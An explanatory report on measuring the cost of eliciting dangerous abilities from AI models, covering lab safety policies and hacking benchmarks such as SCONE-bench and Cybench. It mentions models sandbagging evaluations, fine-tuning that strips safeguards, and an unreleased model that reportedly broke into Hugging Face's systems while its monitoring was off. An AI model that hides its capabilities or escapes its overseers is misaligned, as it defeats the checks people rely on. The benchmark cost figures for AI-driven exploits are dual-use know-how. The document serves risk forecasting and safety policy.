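# Elicitation cost across AI model generations as an early warning of dangerous capabilities

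## What are capability thresholds, and how do labs decide that one is near?

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show a behavior or ability it has. A model that answers a plain question badly may answer it well once a tester rewrites the prompt, adds tools, allows many attempts or trains the model a little further. Elicitation cost is the resources this work takes, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), dollars, hours of expert labor or computing power for training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, rely on elicitation to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the companies intend to apply stronger protections.

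The cost of eliciting a given ability can change from one model generation (one release in a developer's series) to the next. As a hypothetical example, suppose that success at a dangerous task takes $50,000 worth of attempts with one model, $5,000 with its successor and $500 with the model after that. A developer that saw this trend might conclude that people with very little money would soon be able to do the task, and might start building protections before any model crossed the threshold. Whether real costs fall steadily enough to support that conclusion is an open question. Answering it requires knowing what developers test for and how they currently decide that a threshold is near.

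### What a test can measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticize one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A tester who skips them may therefore greatly underestimate what a model can do, an error called under-elicitation.

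A figure for elicitation cost is hard to interpret without knowing what the tester was trying to elicit. Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the ability out of it. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do unasked, such as whether an agent working on an ordinary coding task deletes files it has no reason to touch. Safeguard tests measure how much effort an outsider needs to get past the model's refusal training, filters and monitoring. A single model can be very good at hacking, never attempt it unprompted, and refuse nearly every request for help with it.

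Capability thresholds are about what a model can do, so developers try to test it without its safeguards. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to testing models without harmlessness training, on the assumption that attackers might find a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) or steal the model. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

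Propensity, or what a model tends to do, can still affect a capability test. A model may perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score then understates what it can do. OpenAI plans to respond by using an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, by making a deliberately high estimate of what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

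### Thresholds, proxies and leading indicators

In 2025, Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which risk would rise meaningfully under existing safeguards and the company would need to upgrade them. One example was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

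No company can test directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so developers use proxies: question sets, simulated tasks, laboratory studies with harmless materials, and specialists' opinions. These proxies are better evidence that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, says some evaluations can help rule out a model having reached a threshold, but a pass does not establish that it has.

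In practice, a developer may treat a threshold as crossed because nobody can show that it hasn't been. Anthropic's 2025 policy provides for this, and OpenAI says it has done the same as a precaution, without direct evidence of a crossing. Ruling out a crossing gets harder as models improve, so a yes-or-no verdict is least informative near the threshold, when early warning would be most useful. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

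A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough before an event for people to prepare. For example, the water level at an upstream gauge rises hours before a river floods the town below, which gives residents time to leave. A gauge in the town would measure the flood more accurately but would not warn residents in time.

OpenAI's framework already uses the term "leading indicator", but with a narrower meaning. It places fully automated AI research at its highest level of danger and gives two signs of it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. Either sign means that the model has already reached the level, so the leading indicator comes before the acceleration in research but not before the threshold.

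In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the features that developers' policies share. These features include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during evaluation and concrete timelines for when evaluations take place. A leading indicator would belong with the timelines, since developers need a reason to evaluate a model more thoroughly at some times than at others.

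### Anthropic's fourfold rule and what replaced it

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic tested its models in two stages. It first made a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If the model met the standard, Anthropic began a comprehensive assessment, which it aimed to finish within about a month.

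Effective compute combines the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms in one measure. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have after training with K times the compute, effective compute has risen by a factor of K. A developer that doubles both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms raises effective compute by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, which would have triggered the full assessment.

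The six-month condition matters more for elicitation cost. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so an unchanged model can become more dangerous, and Anthropic wanted to catch that. It used calendar time as a stand-in because, as Anthropic explained, it had no metric for the effect of these improvements and regarded finding one as ongoing research. A fall in the elicitation cost of the same abilities, on the same tasks, is one candidate for that metric.

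The comprehensive assessment put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to map the plausible threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for a realistic attacker could not elicit sufficiently useful results. Those resources could include fine-tuning, expert prompting and a harness (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns). Finally, Anthropic had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of full testing, and how well the model would then do on the same tasks.

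Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set more ambitious requirements for forecasting. Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation, and evaluations were to leave a sixfold buffer so that testers would have warning while models were still well short of a threshold. The October 2024 version dropped both figures. In its online version history, Anthropic acknowledges that in one area it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind. It had used empirical observation and rough estimates instead. It judged the risk to be minimal as long as capabilities rose smoothly with scale, and wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Some of its evaluations in that first year also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as generating several answers and choosing the best.

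Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4 of July 8 (2026) contains neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month rule. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Between reports, it must provide an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also provide one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically for either requirement.

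Anthropic argues that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it now asks for strong arguments about risk instead of listing specific controls. It has also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry because, it argues, a developer that pauses alone lets rivals with weaker protections set the pace. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 adjusted definitions and oversight. For example, version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, request outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

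The new policy does include cost in its threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. "Dramatically" means double the rate of progress in a baseline period that covers at least three model generations. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate brings two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

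The factor of five describes a single moment, when machine researchers cost up to five times as much as human ones. If the ratio fell from 50 in one generation to 15 in the next, the change would have no consequence under the policy, though most readers would take it as a sign that the ratio was approaching five.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels in each. It reserves them for capabilities that could cause severe harm, by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

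| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automation of whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
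| AI self-improvement | The effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automated AI research |

A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, and announced it in *Path to Astra*.

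OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", which means testing with the highest settings, a variant of the model that hardly refuses and the best harness available. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its testers would be expected to fine-tune the model as well, because attackers could. OpenAI still regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, and promises to reassess as techniques improve.

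This matching makes elicitation cost an implicit part of the decision. An ability that costs more to elicit than the imagined attacker's budget does not count toward the threshold until its cost falls within that budget. But a test that stops at the budget gives the same negative result whether eliciting the ability would cost twice the budget or a thousand times the budget, even though only an ability at twice the budget is close to the threshold.

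OpenAI runs its cheaper tests first. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, which have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest the model may have reached High or Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either accept them or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal decision, but the framework includes no rule for deciding what counts as likely.

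OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two events that preceded the announcement. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in preparation, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had the technology to monitor the model that broke out, but had not switched it on in time. Constantin relays the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist,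 Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has been releasing the replacement for its Preparedness Framework in pieces. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. On November 18, it described its protections from research through to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has also suggested using a model's skill at predicting text as one sign that a threshold has been reached, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. No new Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest full text. In May, when it published its separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still called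 the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the European Code

Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to having a warning system. Its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, sets "critical capability levels", the company's name for capability thresholds. The February 2025 version added early warning evaluations for these levels. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, a result indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The company also reserved the right to test more often, or to move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer had become too small.

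An alert threshold is designed to give early warning, since it is set below the capability level that matters. Testers put roughly the same effort into each model and compare scores, whereas a measure of elicitation cost would fix the level of success and track how much effort each model needs to reach it. If testers stop too early, the scores will be too low and the alert will come late. Google DeepMind has admitted that there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough.

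The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also addresses under-elicitation, which is when testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation methods, keeping the risk of under-elicitation low, and matching what realistic misusers could manage. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add safety margins that must allow for possible under-elicitation. They also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, using a method of their choice.

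OpenAI describes its compliance in general terms. It treats the result of a round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, applies "appropriate safety margins" and sorts risks into tiers. The upper tiers are worded similarly to High and Critical. OpenAI gives no figure for the margins in the passages on risk acceptance, so an outsider cannot tell how much under-elicitation they would make up for.

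Outside reviewers have found that this vagueness is widespread. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from practice in other safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, which removed one of the few numerical triggers any developer had published.

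### Elicitation cost as a trigger, and AISI's suggestion

Neither version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy nor version 2 of OpenAI's contains a trigger that depends on the trend in elicitation cost, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds depend on scores. These policies use cost only as a fixed condition. One example is Anthropic's factor of five. Another is OpenAI's rule that it tracks a danger only if nobody could cause the harm with older tools at that scale, with those actors or "for that cost". In both cases the developer compares a cost with a fixed level once and draws no conclusion from how fast the cost is approaching it.

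AISI comes closest to a proposal, suggesting that elicitation experiments could be used for forecasting. What skilled testers can get from a model today may approximate what later models will do with less help, and elicitation costs far less than training a larger model. If good elicitation is worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, as AISI's figure suggests, it corresponds to between one and a little over two of Anthropic's former fourfold steps. A developer that elicited thoroughly might see roughly that far ahead. The calculation is crude because the gain from elicitation varies by task and the next generation will have better elicitation too.

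AISI offers no results in support of the idea and calls it an area of ongoing interest. AISI would study one model at several levels of effort and treat the results as a preview of the next model. A cost trend instead requires testing several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same definition of success, and recording the cost of every attempt, including failures.

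## How is the cost of eliciting a dangerous behavior measured?

The simplest measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes reporting it alongside the success rate. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to succeed after spending about $100, which many attackers could afford. The success rate alone would suggest that the model can barely do the task.

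Let c be the mean cost of an attempt and p the success rate. One success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the cost per success is

C = c / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to compare language models on arithmetic, science and mathematics questions. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure does not change the chance of success on the next attempt.

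Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. In a challenge built around a misused encryption scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, or about $224 per success ($3.81 / 0.017). In a longer challenge that required moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. The model succeeded more than twice as often on the second challenge, but each success cost about four times as much. Irregular argues that testers should treat both challenges as practically solved because these costs are manageable.

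A successful attempt at the longer challenge cost only $7.15, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed attempt runs until it hits the testers' limit. The other $958 or so of the $965 pays for failed attempts, so the total depends partly on where the testers set the limit.

The formula gives the average cost, and an unlucky attacker will pay more. At a success rate of 1.7%, $224 buys about 59 attempts and a 64% chance of at least one success. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 175 attempts, or roughly $670.

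### The first attacker and those who follow

Cost per success leaves out work that an attacker does only once, such as building a harness or training the model further. If that work costs F, an attacker who wants n successes pays

F + nc / p

Suppose a harness costs $50,000 to build and each success then costs $965. The first success costs the builder $50,965, and the average falls to $1,465 over 100 successes. Someone who gets the finished harness for free pays $965 per success. Publishing a harness can therefore make the next person's first successful attack about fifty times cheaper without any change in the model.

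Published figures usually cover only the cost of running the model. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three models from 2025 attempted ten exercises based on real security failures. They solved nine, six of them for less than $1 per success and three for between $1 and $10. These figures exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to supervise it. The models also used a harness that Irregular had built and tuned for such exercises. When the testers pointed the agents at a whole web domain instead of a single target, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents no longer found all nine flaws.

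Irregular acknowledges that the cost per success varies between attackers. A skilled group that invests in its own tools may pay less than the testers did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the harness will pay more. Irregular recommends a safety margin to account for attackers with better methods. It also warns that live systems have defenses and monitoring that test environments often lack, which changes both the success rate and the cost.

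### Tasks that no attempt has solved

When every attempt fails, the measured success rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. But the true success rate, p, may be above zero, in which case the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. After 300 failures in a row, for example, the success rate is probably no higher than 1%.

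Putting this bound into the formula gives a minimum cost per success of c ÷ (3/n), or nc/3. Since nc is the testers' total spending, the cost per success is probably at least a third of that total. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of attempts probably costs $3,300 or more per success, while one that testers abandoned after $2 might cost as little as 67 cents. Irregular uses the same two spending figures to argue that testers should always report how much they spent before giving up.

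Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign of a real limit on the model's ability. This is only weak evidence of a limit, because zero successes set a minimum on the elicitation cost but no maximum. That minimum also applies only to the setup the testers used, and a better harness could immediately raise the success rate.

### Refusals and pooled results

A model's refusals can make its cost per success misleadingly low. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of text. Most models had three attempts at each exercise, 117 in all, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solved exercise, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% at $3.18. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest figure, $0.42, but it refused 106 of its 117 attempts. Its figure was low because the refusals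 cost almost nothing and the other 11 attempts all succeeded.

Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the testers' account, though according to the study other conditions may have changed between the runs. Even so, $0.42 clearly did not measure what hacking with Sol would cost someone who could get past its refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, at a total cost of $1.64. The rule for unsolved tasks gives a minimum of about $0.55 per success, which is correct but gives a developer no information about the model's ability.

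These dollar figures are not directly comparable with Irregular's. Kassianik and colleagues appear to divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of exercises solved in one round. Opus 4.8's total bill of $94.58, for instance, must cover more than one round, because the cap limits a round of 39 attempts to $81.90. Dividing by the total number of successful attempts, as Irregular does, would cut the figures to about a third, or $0.39 for GPT-5.5. Kassianik and colleagues also leave out the cost of servers and of human review of the results.

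Pooling exercises in this way gives the easy ones the most weight, because they supply most of the successes. Erol and colleagues instead calculate a cost for each question and then take the average. One unsolved question would make that average infinite, so they cap each question's cost at the price of hiring a human expert to answer it. The expert's price is a useful comparison for dangerous tasks too, since an attacker who can hire someone for less than the model costs gains little from the model.

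### Tokens, dollars, expert hours and training compute

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much the model reads and writes, whatever the price | Differences between models in the cost of a token; tools and human labor |
| Dollars | What an attacker with a given budget can afford | Whether a fall in cost comes from a better model or a lower price |
| Expert hours | Skill that may be scarce even for an attacker with money | Differences between experts, and what they learn during the test |
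| Training compute | The one-time work of changing the model itself | Collecting data, human labor and the cost of running the finished model |

Measuring cost in both tokens and dollars is most informative, because a fall in dollars per success can have several causes. An attempt costs roughly the number of tokens multiplied by their price, so cost per success can fall because the model needs fewer tokens, because it succeeds more often or because the developer cuts its prices. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* attributes the effect of better models to fewer tokens and more frequent success. Suppose a new model uses half as many tokens per attempt, succeeds twice as often and charges half as much per token. Dollars per success fall eightfold, but tokens per success fall only fourfold, which is the part due to the model's ability.

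An attacker benefits equally from all three. Irregular notes that a hundredfold price cut would turn a $100,000 attack into a $1,000 one, which is a real change in risk. But a developer that wants to know whether its next model will cross a capability threshold has to separate the price cut from the other two. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts beside the dollar figures.

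Ranking models by how much work they do can give the opposite order from ranking them by dollar cost. In the Cybench tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per attempt, against 24 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet cost about half as much in total. Token counts are therefore better for comparing models within one developer's series than for comparing models from different developers, and even within a series, a larger model may need more computing power per token.

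The expert hours needed to elicit a behavior can fall while spending on tokens stays the same. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes attacks that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carried out from simple prompts containing no meaningful knowledge of hacking. People did little more than deal with stalled processes. In 2025, neither novices nor fairly advanced users could complete some of these tasks with chatbots. Expert hours are also a common measure of the effort needed to get past safeguards, but they are hard to compare over time because a tester who has already worked on three models will probably be faster with the fourth.

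### How much further training restores an ability

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Researchers therefore ask how much further training would bring out a hazardous ability or restore one that the developer tried to remove. They measure this in training steps (updates to the model's weights), tokens of training text or GPU hours (one specialized chip running for an hour).

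In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that further training could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. When they filtered text about hazardous biology out of the data before training their models, the models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training. That took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU hours. It is still a small amount of training, about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the models' original training.

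The number of training steps is an imprecise measure of how much training a behavior requires. O'Brien and colleagues list the longest training runs in ten earlier papers, which range from 8 to 3,000 steps, with between 1 and 128 examples per step. Some runs continued well past the point at which they had succeeded, so the list shows how much training researchers did rather than how much the ability required.

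Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied a model whose developers had excluded some viral data from the genetic sequences used to train it. In the easiest case, 0.72 GPU hours were enough for the model to predict excluded sequences as well as it predicted harmless ones. A different skill, predicting the effects of mutations, took 28.9 GPU hours to improve, and its correlation with laboratory results rose only from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak. In the hardest case, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement. The compute needed to restore an ability depends heavily on which ability testers choose and how fully they want to restore it.

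The one-third rule for unsolved tasks does not apply to training, because each training step builds on the last and so is not an independent attempt. If a model still doesn't show the ability after 10,000 steps, we can conclude only that eliciting it takes more than 10,000 steps with that method and data.

For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI instead made a large effort to elicit dangerous abilities and reported the level it reached. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which is below the High level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group also concluded that the larger model did not reach High, even with OpenAI's own advanced training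 methods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Wallace and colleagues did not report how many examples or steps they used. The result was useful for deciding whether to release gpt-oss, but without those numbers its elicitation cost can't be compared with the next model's.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers also use training compute to measure how much elicitation improves a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain for techniques applied after a model's initial training. A technique has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would have. Anthropic's effective compute, the basis of its former fourfold rule, uses the same kind of comparison.

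Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20, in line with the range that AISI cites. When a technique involved fine-tuning, this usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. One technique had a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second trained model choose the best. It had a gain of more than 26. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the original compute (a small F in the earlier formula), but each answer then took 200 times as much compute to produce (a large c).

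The survey did not count human labor. An improved version of this technique used about 0.001% of the original compute but needed 800,000 human judgments, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The measure becomes unreliable when extra training compute barely improves the score, because even a modest improvement then appears to be worth an enormous amount of compute. One of their estimates reached 1.2 million, and they called some of the figures in that group implausibly high. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that no model can do without tools, which rules out many of the agent tasks that matter for hacking.

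Later work suggested that a technique's gain on this measure may not be fixed. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, applied the measure to models trained to reason at length before answering and found a gain of roughly 10, with estimates between 1 and 100. In a comparison of two Claude models, about half of the gain came from longer thinking during use, which multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20. Part of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore offset by the extra tokens used in every attempt.

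Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested methods for the initial training of small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Multiplying the gains of the individual methods predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They also found that some gains grow with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates advances that help mainly at large scale from those whose benefits do not depend on scale.

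These experiments did not test elicitation techniques, which may behave differently. But they suggest that developers should not assume a gain measured on one model generation will hold for the next, or that they can multiply the gains of several techniques to forecast further ahead.

### When cost matters and when it does not

Cost per success matters most when money is the attacker's main obstacle. Irregular is considering attackers with limited resources who can try many targets, retry at little risk after a failure, and profit from an occasional success. For them, ten cheap attempts with a 10% success rate are as good as one expensive attempt that always works.

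An attacker with a single, well-guarded target may not be able to keep retrying, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, close off the route or bring legal and political consequences. If the attacker can make only k attempts before detection, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With three attempts at Irregular's longer challenge, that is 12%, however much money the attacker has. A hypothetical model that cost $1,000 per attempt and succeeded half the time would cost $2,000 per success, about twice Irregular's $965, but three attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

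Retries can also depend on one another if an agent's earlier actions persist in its environment. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found that risk differed significantly between environments where earlier actions persist and those where they do not. The center recommends assessing the two separately.

In three of the exercises by Wiz Research and Irregular, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of their attack attempts, which cost around $2 each. Four or five attempts would usually be enough to succeed once, and that few would be unlikely to set off an alarm.

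The formula also assumes that an attacker can recognize success at no cost. The hacking exercises meet this condition because the model must find a hidden string. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without such a signal, agents reported flaws that did not exist and exaggerated minor ones. In biology, checking whether an answer is right may take laboratory work. If each check costs v, the cost per success becomes (c + v) / p. Suppose an answer costs $1, a laboratory check costs $1,000 and 1% of answers are correct. Each success then costs about $100,000, of which the model's answers account for only $100. Raising the share of correct answers to 10% would cut the cost per success to about $10,000.

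## How fast has the cost of AI hacking fallen from one model to the next?

The best public data on elicitation cost come from hacking tests, where success is easy to check. In the most useful series, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, in just under six months. Later tests cover much stronger models, but few kept the tasks and harness the same and also recorded the cost.

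### SCONE-bench

The series comes from SCONE-bench, which Xiao, Killian and colleagues released in December 2025 after a research project with Anthropic. The benchmark consists of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers money on a blockchain, so a flaw can let an attacker steal the money. An AI agent receives the contract's code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes. It succeeds if it increases its balance of the blockchain's currency by at least 0.1 units. The researchers ran the attacks only in simulation.

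Ten models had eight attempts at each contract, and between them they exploited 207 of the 405. Some models may have read about these attacks during training, so the researchers reported separate results for attacks that happened after the models' training cutoffs. They set the cutoffs at June 1, 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 1, 2025 for the others. The models exploited 19 of these 34 newer contracts, or 56%. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 that were attacked after its own cutoff. A year earlier, the best agents could exploit only 2% of the newer contracts.

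Xiao and colleagues put more weight on simulated revenue than on success rates. Revenue from the newer contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the year, but this growth is a poor measure of elicitation cost. Two contracts supplied 92% of the revenue, and the revenue from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held. A model that learns to exploit one more contract that holds a lot of money can multiply its total revenue without becoming any cheaper to use.

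The researchers also measured cost directly. In October 2025, they ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Running it once on each contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per run. GPT-5 found two vulnerable contracts, so the cost per vulnerable contract was $1,738. The exploits brought in $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109. Because GPT-5 found only two, the confidence interval around $1,738 is very wide.

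That figure depends on both the targets and the model. Most of the money was spent on contracts in which GPT-5 found nothing, and many of them may have had no flaw that could be exploited for profit. An attacker who could rule out half the contracts in advance, while keeping both vulnerable ones, would pay $869 per vulnerability found with the same model. Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters and regard their costs as a rough upper estimate.

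### Four generations of Claude

The researchers found that the median number of tokens used per successful exploit of a newer contract fell by 70.2% from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. They calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits from the same computing budget as six months earlier (1 / (1 − 0.702) ≈ 3.4).

They also give an overall fall of 65.8% and an average fall of 22% per generation, but these two numbers are inconsistent. Four generations have three steps between them, and three successive falls of 22% leave 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.47 of the original cost, a total fall of about 53%.

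The researchers most likely divided 65.8% by three, which gives 21.9%. That would express each fall as a share of Opus 4's cost instead of the preceding model's. At a steady rate, costs would have to fall about 30% per generation to produce a total decline of 65.8%, or about 33% to produce one of 70.2%. The two totals may differ because the researchers mixed averages with medians, since they use both words for the same data.

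The average would also be 22% (21.9% before rounding) if two of the steps brought no change and the third brought the whole fall of 65.8%. A developer planning ahead could cautiously project a steady fall of 30% per generation onto its next model, but a single large drop would give it no rate to project.

The token counts are approximate, because the researchers estimated them by dividing the number of characters by four. They also appear to cover only the contracts that a model exploited. A newer model may exploit harder contracts that earlier models could not, and these may take more tokens. The median would then understate how much token use had fallen on the easier contracts.

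### Splitting a fall in cost into three factors

Tokens are one of three factors in the cost per success, C:

C = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

In this hypothetical example, a developer gets from $400 to $40 per success in two ways:

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $10 | 2 million | 5% | $400 |
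| Old model after a price cut | $1 | 2 million | 5% | $40 |
| Better model at the old price | $10 | 1 million | 25% | $40 |

The difference between the last two rows matters only to an attacker who cannot retry freely. With three attempts, the old model has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 58% for the better model.

The 70.2% fall on SCONE-bench comes mostly from the middle factor, so any savings from lower prices or higher success rates would be mostly additional.

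Rising success rates reduce costs less as models improve, because they cannot exceed 100%. According to *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. The share found rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut the cost of each find by a third if the cost per attempt stayed the same. Any large fall in cost after that has to come from fewer tokens or lower prices.

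### The price of a fixed capability

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier reported Epoch AI's finding that the price of a fixed capability, such as answering PhD-level science questions at least as well as GPT-4, falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Cottier was unsure whether prices would keep falling at this pace, but fairly confident that a new ability becomes much cheaper soon after the best models gain it.

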